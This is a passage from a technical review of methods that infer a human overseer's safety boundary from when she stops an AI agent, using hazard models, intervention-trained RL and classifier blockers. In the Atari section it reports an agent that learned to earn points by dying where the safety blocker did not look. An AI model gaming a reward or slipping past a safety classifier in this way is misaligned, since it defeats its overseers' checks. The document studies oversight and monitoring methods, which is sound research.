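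Neither study establishes whether individual overseers are consistent in when they intervene. Modgil argues that there is no single ground truth for when to intervene, but each annotator's final labels came from one pass through one run, so the annotators' consistency is unknown. The CSIRO participants each saw four different recordings. Their data could show whether the same people were early every time, but the published analysis compares only groups.

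If boundaries differ between overseers, someone has to decide whose boundary the agent should respect. An agent that works for one person can respect that person's boundary. If the agent serves many people, the developer might choose the lowest level to which, say, a tenth of them object, which requires knowing the whole distribution of boundaries.

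## What stop times can and cannot say about the boundary

Collecting more runs shrinks some errors in the estimated boundary but not others. An unknown reaction delay, for example, misplaces the boundary by the same amount no matter how many runs the analyst has. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data would determine its value. To prove that a quantity is not identified, they look for two values that would produce exactly the same data, as Tsiatis did for competing reasons to stop. Such pairs exist for the boundary too, and telling them apart requires evidence other than stop times.

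### Late entry or late reaction

The simplest model of a late stop has three states. A run begins safe, becomes unsafe at a moment nobody records, and ends when the overseer stops it. Suppose that safe runs become unsafe at a constant rate λ per minute, and that she stops unsafe runs at a constant rate ρ. The density of the stopping time is then

f(t) = [λρ / (ρ − λ)] × [exp(−λt) − exp(−ρt)]

Swapping λ and ρ changes the sign of both brackets, so their product stays the same. The stopping time is the sum of two waiting times, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its parts. Rates of 0.1 and 0.4 therefore produce the same stopping times as rates of 0.4 and 0.1, although the two situations are very different:

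| | Entry 0.1, reaction 0.4 | Entry 0.4, reaction 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until a run becomes unsafe | 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Average time from danger to stop | 2.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Runs still going after 10 minutes | 48% | 48% |
| Share of those runs that are unsafe | 24% | 96% |

With unlimited stopping times, the analyst would learn both rates but not which is the entry rate and which is the overseer's reaction rate. One outside fact is enough to decide. If the overseer takes two or three minutes on average to react to planted dangers, her reaction rate must be 0.4 rather than 0.1. The analyst could also make the agent work twice as fast, which doubles the entry rate but should leave the reaction rate unchanged. The rates would then be 0.2 and 0.4 if the entry rate was originally 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.1 if it was originally 0.4.

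Even with the rates in the right order, he knows only how soon runs tend to become unsafe. To find out which states are unsafe, he needs a log of the states. A log doesn't remove the ambiguity if every run follows the same path, however. In the running example, suppose the first stops come at level 8. The boundary could be at 8 with no delay, at 7 with a delay of one step, or at 6 with a delay of two. Changing the starting level and the size of the agent's steps separates the three. The table shows the level at which the first stops would come:

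| Boundary and delay | Start at 0, one level per step | Start at 7, one level per step | Start at 0, two levels per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, no delay | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7, one step | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 6, two steps | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Each row has its own pattern, so the analyst can recover both the boundary and the delay without timing the overseer separately. He has to assume her delay is the same number of steps in all three conditions.

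### A threshold in the overseer's mind

The three-state model treats danger as an event to which the overseer reacts after a random time. An alternative is to model her doubts as building up until she stops the agent. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews models of this kind, in which an event happens when a process, usually unobservable, first reaches a threshold. In one example, the process is the distance between the positions of management and labour, and a strike ends when that distance reaches zero. Zhu and colleagues' overseer similarly takes over when recent costs add up to more than a threshold.

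For an overseer, the process could be her confidence in the agent. It starts at x₀ and changes by μ per minute on average, with random fluctuations of variance σ² per minute, and she stops the agent when it reaches zero. The density of the stopping time is

f(t) = x₀ / √(2πσ²t³) × exp(−(x₀ + μt)² / (2σ²t))

If the overseer's confidence tends to fall (μ below 0), she eventually stops every run. If it tends to rise, she stops only a fraction exp(−2x₀μ/σ²) of runs. With x₀ = 2, μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, she stops 14% of runs and never stops the rest, however long the analyst watches.

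Doubling x₀, μ and σ together leaves this density unchanged, because the data don't determine the unit of confidence. Lee and Whitmore therefore fix σ at 1. This makes x₀ and μ identifiable in principle, but they can still be hard to separate because the average stopping time depends only on their ratio, x₀/|μ|. An overseer who starts with confidence 6 and loses 1 per minute takes six minutes on average to halt the agent, as does one who starts with 3 and loses 0.5 per minute. Their stopping times have standard deviations of 2.4 and 4.9 minutes respectively, but small samples and censoring can hide this difference, as Lee and Whitmore point out.

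Their remedy is to add measurements that are correlated with the hidden process. AIDS researchers have used counts of a type of immune cell this way. Someone analyzing stops could ask the overseer to rate her concern every few minutes, or use the logged risk level if he believes she responds to it.

Known starting points also help locate the boundary, even if the log omits what happened afterwards. Suppose that stops come after 12 minutes on average when runs start at level 0, and after 8 minutes when they start at level 2. The agent takes 4 minutes to climb two levels, so it reaches level 6 in 12 minutes, and the analyst would put the boundary there. A constant reaction delay would make this estimate too high. If the overseer took two minutes to react, the averages would be 14 and 10 minutes, and the analyst would put the boundary at level 7.

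### Caution multiplied by cost

In Poletti and colleagues' model, stops reveal only the product of the overseer's worriedness and the expected cost. The same problem arises in a newer model of an overseer who looks back instead of ahead. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine several kinds of human feedback to infer what an agent should do. Their hazard for a stop is

h(t) = 1 − exp(−k × [Δ(t) + r × Δ(t − 1) + r² × Δ(t − 2) + …])

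where Δ(t) is the value the agent lost at step t by not taking the best action, r sets how quickly the overseer forgives old mistakes, and k is how unforgiving she is. Doubling every reward doubles every Δ, and halving k then restores the original hazards.

The scale of the costs affects the boundary only if the overseer tolerates some cost. If she accepts only states with no cost, the boundary lies where the hazard rises above zero. Suppose instead that she tolerates costs up to 0.75, and that the product of worriedness and cost is 0.1 at level 5, 0.5 at level 6 and 1.0 at level 7. Two different boundaries then fit the same stops. If her worriedness is 1, the costs equal these products, and only level 7 is unsafe. If it is 0.5, the costs are 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0, and level 6 is unsafe too.

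The analyst can settle this by asking her one question, whether level 6 is acceptable. If she accepts it, every state with a product of 0.5 or less is acceptable to her, including states he never asked about. If she rejects it, every state with a product of 0.5 or more is unsafe. Even without any stops, he could find her boundary among the example's ten levels with at most four such questions, by halving the range each time. Stops become more useful when states differ in many ways and have no obvious order, because the fitted costs provide one.

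Baur and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong value for k, the overseer's readiness to stop. In two small grid worlds with simulated overseers, an agent trained on stops alone kept 35% and 22% of its performance. When the agent also learned from demonstrations, comparisons and ratings, it kept 100% and 90%. The large drop with stops alone is somewhat surprising, since rescaling all rewards doesn't change which behaviour is best. One possible reason is that the method uses a prior assumption about how large rewards are, which a wrong value of k would contradict.

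### States the agent never visits

The likelihood has no factor for a state that no agent reached, so it is the same whether or not the overseer would accept that state. In the running example, if no run goes past level 5 and the overseer stops none of them, boundaries at 6 and at 20 fit the data equally well.

A model that describes states by features only partly avoids this problem. It makes a prediction for every state, but those predictions are reliable only to the extent that the features vary in the data. If every deletion in the data takes place in a shared folder, the overseer may object to deletions or to any change in shared folders. More runs like these won't show which, but runs with deletions in a private folder would.

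Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this point. They use Jeon and colleagues' model, in which the rewards before the stop cancel out. What remains involves only features that appear in that run, so the stop provides no information about any others. Comparisons between two separate runs don't have this restriction, so even with unlimited feedback in one environment, stops leave more possible rewards open than comparisons do. They also prove that a second environment rules out further rewards if it allows combinations of features that the first does not.

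The number of environments needed depends on the task. Larian and colleagues wrote an algorithm that is given the true reward and chooses which layouts of a grid world to teach in. In a world with lava, it used an average of 12 layouts when teaching by stops, 7.5 with comparisons and 5.5 with demonstrations. Without lava, it used 5.8 with stops, 6.3 with comparisons and 4.3 with demonstrations. When layouts and runs were chosen at random, stops were better than comparisons for teaching the lava task, because the stops fell just before the agent entered lava, while two random runs rarely differed in whether they touched it. Stops are thus most informative close to the danger. A real analyst should expect to need more layouts than the algorithm did, because it was given the true reward.

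Observing stops in more environments may also narrow down where the boundary lies without determining it exactly. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses an agent's choices about when to stop in several environments to infer its costs. The result is a set of possible costs that all satisfy the same linear inequalities.

Runs that nobody stopped provide similarly limited evidence. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) study what can be inferred about other behaviour from examples of safe behaviour when each constraint limits the total cost of a run. Suppose that one acceptable agent makes four deletions and no payments per run, and another makes four payments and no deletions. An agent that averages two of each must also be acceptable, because its total cost is the average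 of two acceptable totals. An agent that averages three of each might not be, because a limit of four such actions per run would allow both original agents but forbid this one. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any behaviour that is not a mixture of the demonstrated ones, some set of constraints fits all the demonstrations and rules that behaviour out.

### Unsafe states and states that lead to them

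A car heading for a tree may be going too fast to brake in time, so that a collision is certain before it happens. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that safe demonstrations cannot separate such states from the collision itself. A driver who wants only to avoid hitting the tree must also avoid every state from which she would be certain to hit it, so she drives the same way as someone who set out to avoid all those states. A method that learns constraints from safe driving recovers the larger set, which includes both the collision and the states that make it unavoidable. That set depends on the car, so the learned constraint would be too strict for a car with better brakes, which could still stop in time from some of those states.

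Stops can distinguish the unsafe set from the states that inevitably lead to it, which safe demonstrations cannot do. Suppose that the agent in the running example cannot turn back once it reaches level 4. Safe runs then stay at level 3 or below, so an analyst who sees only those runs has no evidence about levels 4 and 5. An overseer who responds only to present danger lets the agent pass through both levels and stops it only at level 6 or above. The hazard is 0 at levels 4 and 5 and positive at 6, which shows that levels 4 and 5 lead to the unsafe set without belonging to it. The drawback is that the overseer has to let the agent become unsafe. An overseer who looks ahead avoids this, but she may stop the agent at level 4 or 5, and her stops then no longer distinguish the two sets.

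The distinction matters as soon as developers use the stops to train an agent. Pronovost and colleagues point out that an action that carries no risk of a stop can still lead to a state where a stop is unavoidable. They therefore call an action permissible only if some policy that minimizes stops would take it. In the example, moving from level 3 to level 4 never prompts a stop, but it isn't permissible. An analyst should record the unsafe set separately from the permissible actions, because the unsafe set describes what the overseer accepts, while the permissible actions also depend on what the agent can do. If the developers gave the agent a way to turn back, the unsafe set would stay the same, but the permissible actions would have to be worked out again.

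### Policies that avoid every stop

Even an agent that knows exactly which actions draw stops may not know what its overseer wants. Pronovost and colleagues explain this with geometry. For any policy, let d(s, a) be the share of its time that the agent spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting less. If φ(s, a) is the probability that this action draws a stop, the expected rate of stops is

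I(d) = Σ φ(s, a) × d(s, a)

The achievable values of d form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Because I(d) is a weighted sum, it is lowest either at a single corner or along a whole face.

The possible behaviours of a lander that divides its time between landing safely, hovering and diving form a triangle, with one pure behaviour at each corner. If the overseer stops only dives, the behaviours that draw no stops form the side between landing and hovering. Stops cannot rank these behaviours, because all of them have a stop rate of zero. If she also stopped the agent for hovering, only the landing corner would remain. In general, an overseer who objects to every departure from the best action leaves a single policy. If she objects to only one bad action, a huge number of policies remain, many of which fail at the task. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) likewise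 allows for an observer whose reasons for ending a run may not align with the task's reward.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assumes that overseers are closer to the strict kind. Its method gives the agent a reward of −1 at the step before an intervention and 0 at all other steps, and trains it to maximise this reward. The simulated expert intervenes with a probability of about 0.95 when its action is clearly better than the agent's. On three simulated control tasks, where a reference expert scores 100, agents trained this way averaged 78, 104 and 109. When the interventions came at random times, they averaged 35, 67 and 91. The timing was clearly informative, although the high score with random timing on the third task suggests that the agents also learned much from the expert's actions and the initial data. A real robot arm supervised by one person learned to insert a peg every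 time after six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes.

Pronovost and colleagues used RLIF to train the lander that learned to stay away from the ground. Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), adds a second source of information. It starts from a prior policy π₀, which the developers might train by imitating demonstrations, and penalises the agent for departing from it. The agent maximises the expected sum, discounted over steps, of

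−φ(s, a) − ω × KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the agent's choice of actions in a state differs from the prior's, and ω sets the weight of that difference. When ω is very small, the agent gives priority to avoiding stops and uses the prior's preferences to choose among the policies that avoid them best. RLIF is equivalent to using a prior that chooses actions at random. The lander learned to land with RIFT.

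RIFT also did much better when stops came late. Pronovost and colleagues did not test people. They simulated slow reactions by delaying each stop by a fixed number of steps, or until the flight ended if that came sooner. The table shows how often the trained lander succeeded:

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

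The RLIF figures for delays up to 20 steps have margins of error of 16 to 27 percentage points, so the differences among them mean little. The collapse at 32 steps is clear. By then the penalty probably falls on actions that had little to do with the original error.

RIFT's success was measured by whether the lander landed, and the prior already contained information about landing, so this success does not mean that RIFT recovered the boundary from late stops. Another experiment supports this reading. Pronovost and colleagues built a prior from the stop signal alone, and it landed successfully in almost half of its attempts. RIFT hardly changed that rate, because the prior contained only information that the stops had already provided.

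RIFT tolerated missed stops much better than false alarms. When the simulated overseer missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop, RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 20% for RLIF. Random misses lower the hazard by the same factor in every unsafe state, so the relative hazards of those states don't change. False alarms end runs early, so the data don't include the states that would have followed. When false alarms would have interrupted 99% of successful flights, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's 59%.

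The training algorithm also has to handle stops correctly. If it treats a stop as the end of the run, with no further reward to come, the agent can learn to avoid stops even when they carry no penalty. In a test without stop penalties, this alone made the lander's success rate collapse. Pronovost and colleagues instead treat the stop as a form of censoring, in which the rest of the run is unknown, and let the algorithm estimate what the agent would have earned had it continued.

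### Stops based on an expert's route

Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, deliberately give the agent no further reward after a stop. Their agent already knows the reward for its task, and they use stops to prevent useless exploration. They observe which states an expert visits and stop the agent when it goes anywhere else, which reverses the usual inference from stops to unacceptable states.

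One method estimates, for each state, the probability that the expert visits it at least once in a run. It then removes the least visited states, as long as the removed states' probabilities add up to no more than an allowance ξ. If the probabilities are exact, at most a fraction ξ of the expert's runs enter a removed state. A run of H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step can lose at most H, so the best policy in the remaining states earns at most ξ × H less than the expert. With 100 steps and an allowance of 0.02, the loss is at most 2 points out of 100.

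Estimating the probabilities from a limited number of runs adds an error ε to ξ, and the guarantee for this case is very loose. It requires about 106,000 demonstrations for a world with ten states, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, but in a simulated walk across slippery ice, ten demonstrations were enough to choose good stopping rules. Removing half of the states in the ice simulation sped up learning considerably and barely affected the final result. In another test, an agent learned to make a simulated cheetah run. Stops prevented it from flipping the cheetah over and scooting along on its back, which it often did without them.

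These stops mark states the expert did not need, dangerous or not. Ainsworth and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a cluttered room. Its supervisor might stop it for hitting furniture, but also for wandering into another room irrelevant to the task.

The method can also be too permissive. The expert always passes through the starting position, so a robot that never moves is never stopped, much like the hovering lander. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using a separate set of allowed states for each time step, or stopping the robot when it visits a state more often than the expert did. In their experiments the task's reward discourages standing still, but an analyst who has only the stops lacks that safeguard.

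Their method also forbids states that nobody has visited, whereas RLIF penalises only what has drawn an intervention. Forbidding unvisited states does little harm if the expert's runs already cover everything the task requires, but it rules out any safer route that the expert never tried.

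## Hazard models and per-step classifiers compared on evidence

No published study appears to have had people stop an agent around a known unsafe region and then compared how well a hazard model and a per-step classifier recovered that region. The available evidence is indirect, since some studies train classifiers on human interventions, others fit hazard models to machine failures, and a few train the same network both ways. The two methods give identical estimates when they use the same rows, features and link function, so any difference between them must come from something else, such as the labels, the treatment of runs that nobody stopped, or the rule that turns a prediction into an alarm.

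### A classifier that blocks actions

Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an untrained agent play three Atari games, slowed down enough for a human to keep up. Two of the researchers served as overseers, for about 4.5 hours per game. The team defined one catastrophe per game: moving the paddle into a zone near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The overseer replaced any action about to cause one. The team then trained a classifier, the blocker, on these decisions, and it took over from the overseer.

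In Pong and Space Invaders the agent caused no catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong blocker even held back an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. Road Runner was harder, though the final blocker cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier version failed because, after 16 million frames, the agent had learned to earn extra points by dying in the top right corner of the screen, which the blocker did not classify as dangerous, and replaying part of the level. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained blocker let through about one twentieth as many deaths.

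A hazard model trained on the same frames would probably have missed the same corner. It would have added little in the other two games either, because the overseer judged every action and play continued after each block. There was almost no delay, no censoring and only one reason to intervene. Pong's forbidden zone has a known boundary, but Saunders and colleagues counted catastrophes and did not measure the blocker's boundary. They set the blocker's threshold low to avoid misses, so it may also have blocked actions in some safe positions.

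They calculated the cost in human time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, the overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, and the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once an agent has learned to avoid the zone, it attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of examples would take 110 days. The estimate was at least a year for a game such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent needs a long time to reach all the dangerous ledges. *Look Before You Leap* (2021), which studied the same approach, kept oversight to between three and five hours per task, partly by sometimes starting the agent near the obstacle. Hazard models also need examples of stops, so they don't avoid this demand for human time.

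### Predicting when web users step in

Classifiers do less well when people choose for themselves when to intervene. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, introduced CowCorpus, a collection of 400 runs in which 20 people used an agent on real websites. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten of their own choice. They could pause the agent, act themselves and hand control back. The researchers grouped them by how often, how much and how late they intervened, and by whether they returned control:

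- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and alternated with the agent.
- Collaborative users stepped in earlier and briefly, and consistently returned control.
- Hands-off users let the agent do nearly everything.

People said they intervened to correct errors, to enforce preferences they had sometimes not stated, and to help with pages the agent could not handle. Some also stopped the agent in advance to prevent mistakes, especially ones they could not undo, and only this reason resembles a safety objection. Even a model that predicted these interventions perfectly would therefore not show what the users considered unsafe.

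Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict, before each action, whether the user would intervene. They compared them with commercial models from 2024 and 2025 and with two fixed rules:

| Predictor | Step accuracy | F1 on interventions | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 0.853 | 0 | 0 |
| Always predicts an intervention | 0.147 | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned | 0.853 | 0.302 | 0.303 |
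| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.681 | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.681 | 0.286 | 0.262 |

The best fine-tuned model, Gemma, was no more accurate than a rule that never predicts an intervention. Its scores on the 251 test steps imply that it caught 8 of 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. Guo and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4% (percentage points), but before fine-tuning, the models were accurate on less than a quarter of steps, far worse than never predicting an intervention.

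The timing score rewards a model for flagging the exact step at which the user intervened and penalises false alarms before it:

score = σ(1 if the exact step is flagged, otherwise 0, − 0.2 × Σ d²) / σ(1)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and d is the number of steps by which each false alarm came too early. A model that flags only the right step scores 1. An additional false alarm lowers the score to 0.94 if it comes one step early and to 0.42 if it comes three steps early. By this formula, a model that never flags anything would score 0.68, but its published score is 0, so the researchers presumably treat this case separately.

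The score measures how well a model imitates the user's timing, which is a poor guide to the safety boundary when users are late. Suppose the overseer in the running example reacts two steps late and stops the agent at level 8. A model that flags levels 6, 7 and 8 scores 0.68 even though all three are unsafe, while a model that flags only level 8 gets the maximum score.

Guo and colleagues left the Hands-off group out of training and testing because it contained no interventions. In time-to-event terms, they discarded censored runs and chose which ones by their outcome. About 14% of the remaining 1,498 steps have an intervention. If the excluded users had contributed another 500 steps, the rate would fall to about 11%, and any model trained without those steps would predict too many interventions. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robots, instead keeps censored attempts. It measures how long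 each operation takes and records an unfinished attempt as a censored time when an operator stops the episode or time runs out.

### Hazard models for machine failures

Hazard models have a better record at deciding when to act, although on a different problem. Damera Venkata and Bhattacharyya, in *When to Intervene* (2022), study how to replace a machine part as late as possible without letting it fail. They choose the time of intervention to minimise

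E[time left before the failure] + C × P(the failure comes first)

where C is the cost of missing a failure. At every step, their model reads the sensor history and predicts a hazard for each future step. They call this changing set of predictions a hazard-rate process. They prove that, if the current state contains everything relevant about the past, these hazards are enough to determine the best time to intervene. The rule compares the expected remaining time with the expected cost of waiting. If the hazard only rises as failure approaches, it follows from their formula that one should intervene as soon as C times the next step's hazard reaches 1. With C = 8, that means a hazard of 0.125, and with C = 64, about 0.016.

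Damera Venkata and Bhattacharyya tested the rule on NASA's simulated data from 218 aircraft engines with 21 sensors, and on Microsoft's data from 100 machines with 720 failures. They compared it with two common methods, a classifier that predicts whether a failure will occur within a fixed window and a fixed threshold on the predicted time to failure. For a given share of missed failures, their rule left less unused time on both data sets. They report this as curves for 125 values of C, with medians over ten random splits, rather than as a single margin.

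The gain over the fixed threshold comes from letting the threshold vary over time, since both methods used the same hazard model trained with the same time-to-event likelihood. The gain over the classifier could come from that likelihood, the new decision rule, or both, because the comparison changed both at once. Access to history doesn't explain either gain, since all three methods used the same type of network to read the last 128 steps.

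These models also predict critical events such as engine failure, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Applied to stops, they would predict when an overseer is about to stop the agent. That could help the agent ask for permission in time, but it would not show how long before the stop the agent had crossed the overseer's boundary.

### The same network trained both ways

The study closest to a direct comparison uses human judgements of danger. In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) trained an alarm for an off-road driving robot on recordings in which a person took control before an accident. Three annotators marked the earliest moment in each recording at which driving on would lead into the hazard. The median of their answers, called the onset, served as the event. Kang and Seo tested the alarm on 142 events at five new sites, allowing every method about ten false alarms per hour. They counted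 an event as detected if the alarm sounded between the onset and the intervention.

They kept the input features, network and alarm rule the same and changed what the network learned to predict:

| Training target | Events detected |
|---|---|
| Whether the onset comes within four seconds | 9 |
| Separate yes-or-no labels for eight half-second intervals | 4 |
| The same intervals with a survival likelihood | 45 |
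| As above, with onsets weighted by physical evidence | 85 |

The increase from 4 to 45 comes from using the correct risk set rather than from choosing a hazard model over a classifier. The survival version removes the intervals after the onset, when the event has already happened, while the other version keeps them. A classifier that also removed them would be the same model as the survival version.

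The gap between 9 and 45 is harder to interpret. The chance of an onset within four seconds can be calculated from the eight hazards, so with unlimited data both models should rank moments in the same order. With only 163 training events, the more detailed labels may have helped. The alarm rule could also have favoured these labels, because it adds up evidence only from scores far above their normal level. When Kang and Seo sounded the alarm on single high scores instead, their best model detected 53 events rather than 85.

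The researchers used the robot's tilt as physical evidence. If the robot had not tilted noticeably before the onset, they treated the event as censored at that point. This improved the labels rather than the likelihood, and 32 of the 40 additional detections came from one site.

Delay also mattered. When Kang and Seo trained the network on the time of the intervention instead of the onset, it detected only 34 events. An analyst with a log of stops has no onset annotations. The annotators also had an advantage over a live overseer because they knew that an intervention followed. The onset is their judgement of when the danger began, so the study doesn't test whether the network can recover a known boundary.

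Hospital data show a smaller advantage. Yèche, Burger and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction*, trained the same type of network with both likelihoods to predict three emergencies in intensive care. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve in per cent, where higher is better, first for predictions at each time step and then for alarms:

| Measure | Model | Circulatory failure | Ventilation | Decompensation |
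|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | Classifier | 39.0 | 34.3 | 37.1 |
| Each step | Survival | 37.4 | 21.5 | Did not converge |
| Each step | Survival, after two fixes | 40.7 | 34.5 | 37.4 |
| Alarms | Classifier | 66.0 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Alarms | Survival, after two fixes | 75.2 | 64.2 | 70.0 |
| Alarms | Classifier, smoothed labels | 76.4 | 64.7 | 68.4 |
| Alarms | Survival, fixed and smoothed | 77.5 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

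The plain survival model did worst because each event came with a very large number of rows labelled 0. It became clearly better than the classifier at raising alarms after two fixes, which were to start training from the observed event rates and to ignore times beyond the period of interest. But most of its lead disappeared once the classifier's labels rose gradually as the event approached instead of switching from 0 to 1. With smoothing in both models, the remaining differences are 1.1, 0.1 and 2.5 points. Yèche and colleagues gained up to two more points by giving priority to imminent events. This requires knowing when within the period the risk lies, which a classifier with a single output does not provide.

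*Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) compared classifiers with survival models at predicting sudden losses of control over the hot gas in three experimental fusion reactors. On each reactor, the best classifier with a fixed time horizon beat both survival models that covered the whole time to the event. Smoothing again helped, raising the classifier's ranking score on one reactor from 0.73 at best to 0.82. Small differences in the alarm results mean little, because the results varied widely between training runs. On that same reactor, one method had F1 scores of 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61 in different runs.

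The two kinds of model in that study also differ in what they predict. The classifiers predict whether a disruption will occur before the experiment ends, while the survival models predict what would happen if the experiment continued. This resembles the difference between the cumulative incidence and the cause-specific hazard. Koshizuka and Yaguchi want useful alarms, and the classifiers' prediction may be better for that purpose. An analyst looking for a boundary needs the survival models' prediction, even if it produces worse alarms.

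These comparisons show no consistent advantage for the time-to-event likelihood itself. The larger gains come from choices that either method can adopt. Removing rows after the event accounts for much of Kang and Seo's result. The progress rule of Teegavarapu and colleagues suggests that history can also help, but either method can use history as input features. Better treatment of delay improved Kang and Seo's results and helped Zhu and colleagues' method outperform window labels, but both relied on information that people supplied afterward.

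### Designing a fair test

A direct test needs a simulator with a boundary that is known to the researchers but hidden from the models. Pong with a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen would work. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) uses a similar danger zone to test whether an agent still avoids it when interventions are switched off. In the proposed test, the agent would keep moving while overseers watched, and pressing their button would end the run instead of blocking one action.

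The researchers would teach the overseers where the zone begins and then hide the line. They should use still pictures to check that each overseer has learned where the line is, or they will blame the models for the overseers' mistakes. The paddle should start at different heights and move at different speeds, so that its position doesn't depend only on elapsed time. Judging by Balan and Putter's simulations, thirty overseers with ten runs each per condition would be enough to detect moderate differences between overseers.

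Both models should get the same rows, features, link function and amount of tuning, and each overseer's runs should all go into either the training data or the test data. Researchers should also use the same rule for both models to turn hazards into a boundary. In the running example, the hazard in unsafe states is 0.4, so a classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5 would classify every level as safe. A threshold of 0.1 on the same predictions would put the boundary at 6.

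A second classifier should follow common practice, with balanced classes, no step number and only the runs that ended in a stop. Correcting these choices one at a time would show how much each contributes. The researchers would then vary four conditions separately:

- **Delay.** The software waits zero, two or five steps after the button press before it halts the agent.
- **Censoring.** Some runs have random step limits, and in others a filter ends the run when the paddle approaches the zone.
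- **Reasons.** Some agents are tediously slow, and overseers have separate buttons for danger and impatience.
- **Overseers.** Some groups lose points for missed dangers and others for needless stops, which should make them stricter or laxer without moving the line.

### Measures of success

The most direct measure is the boundary error, the estimated boundary minus the true one. With several features, researchers can instead calculate the share of states a model misclassifies, using an even grid so that rarely visited states count too. They should separately report how many unsafe states the model classifies as safe, because these errors are usually worse than rejecting safe states.

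Calibration compares predicted with observed hazards. Among steps with a predicted hazard of 0.4, overseers should stop the agent in about 40%. The Brier score over time measures the accuracy of the survival function. At each step t, it is the average over runs of

(1 if the run has had no stop by t, otherwise 0, − predicted S(t))²

and lower is better. If a run is censored before t, nobody knows which value to use, so the analyst leaves it out and gives the remaining runs inverse-probability-of-censoring weights.

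None of these predictive measures can replace the boundary error. Suppose that every stop in the running example arrives two steps late. The table compares a model that has the correct boundary but ignores the delay with one that fits the late stops:

| Measure | Boundary at 6 | Boundary at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary error | 0 | 2 levels too high |
| Unsafe levels from 6 to 9 passed as safe | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
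| Predicted hazard at level 6 (observed: 0) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Brier score at step 6 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Brier score at step 8 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The model with the wrong boundary is perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier scores because it predicts the stops correctly. Detecting the error in its boundary requires knowing the true boundary.

The time-dependent AUC measures ranking. At a given step, it is the probability that a run the overseer stops has a higher predicted hazard than a run she lets continue, with ties counting one half. Suppose 50 runs are at level 5 and 50 are at level 7, and she stops 20 of those at level 7. A model with the correct hazards scores only 0.81, because it assigns the same hazard to all the runs at level 7, including the 30 she lets continue. A model with its boundary at 7 ranks these runs the same way and also scores 0.81.

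Comparing runs at the same step prevents run length from inflating a model's score. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this inflation can be in tests of robot failure detectors. Successful runs end early and failures continue to the time limit, so an alarm that waits long enough catches only failures. On one pushing task, a clock with no sensors scored 0.971 in balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes), while a real detector scored 0.712. In a separate experiment with 816 runs, changing only the rule for ending them raised the clock's score from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.965. Li and colleagues therefore compare only runs still going at a chosen step, where the clock gives every run the same score.

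Developers who want to use the boundary for alarms need to test the alarms separately. *StepSafe* (2026) gives a monitor no credit for preventing harm if it intervenes once the harm is no longer preventable. *RESCUE* (2026) found that acting on an alarm doesn't necessarily improve the outcome, even when detection is well timed.

### Where the mathematics predicts a tie

Two models with the same set-up should tie in every condition, including those in which both are wrong. The table shows what could separate them:

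| Condition | Expected result with the same rows | What could create a difference |
|---|---|---|
| No complications | Both correct | A different threshold or class weights |
| Fixed delay of two steps | Both two levels too high | Shifting the risk label in only one model |
| Random step limits | Both correct | Padding or deleting the expired runs |
| Filter that ends risky runs | Both biased if the log omits what the filter saw | Extra features or weights in only one model |
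| Impatient stops | Both correct if they use only the danger button | Pooling the two buttons |
| Strict and lax overseers | Same boundary, same misleading decline in hazard | A frailty term in only one model |

A programmer could make any of these changes to a classifier as well as to a hazard model. For example, they could add a frailty term to any logistic regression.

When the delay varies, however, as in the earlier example (one, two or three steps, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), the hazard is 0 at level 6, 0.5 at level 7, 0.6 at level 8 and 1 at level 9. A per-step model of either kind puts the boundary at level 7, no matter how many runs it is fitted to, but a model of the whole run that includes the delay probabilities puts it at level 6.

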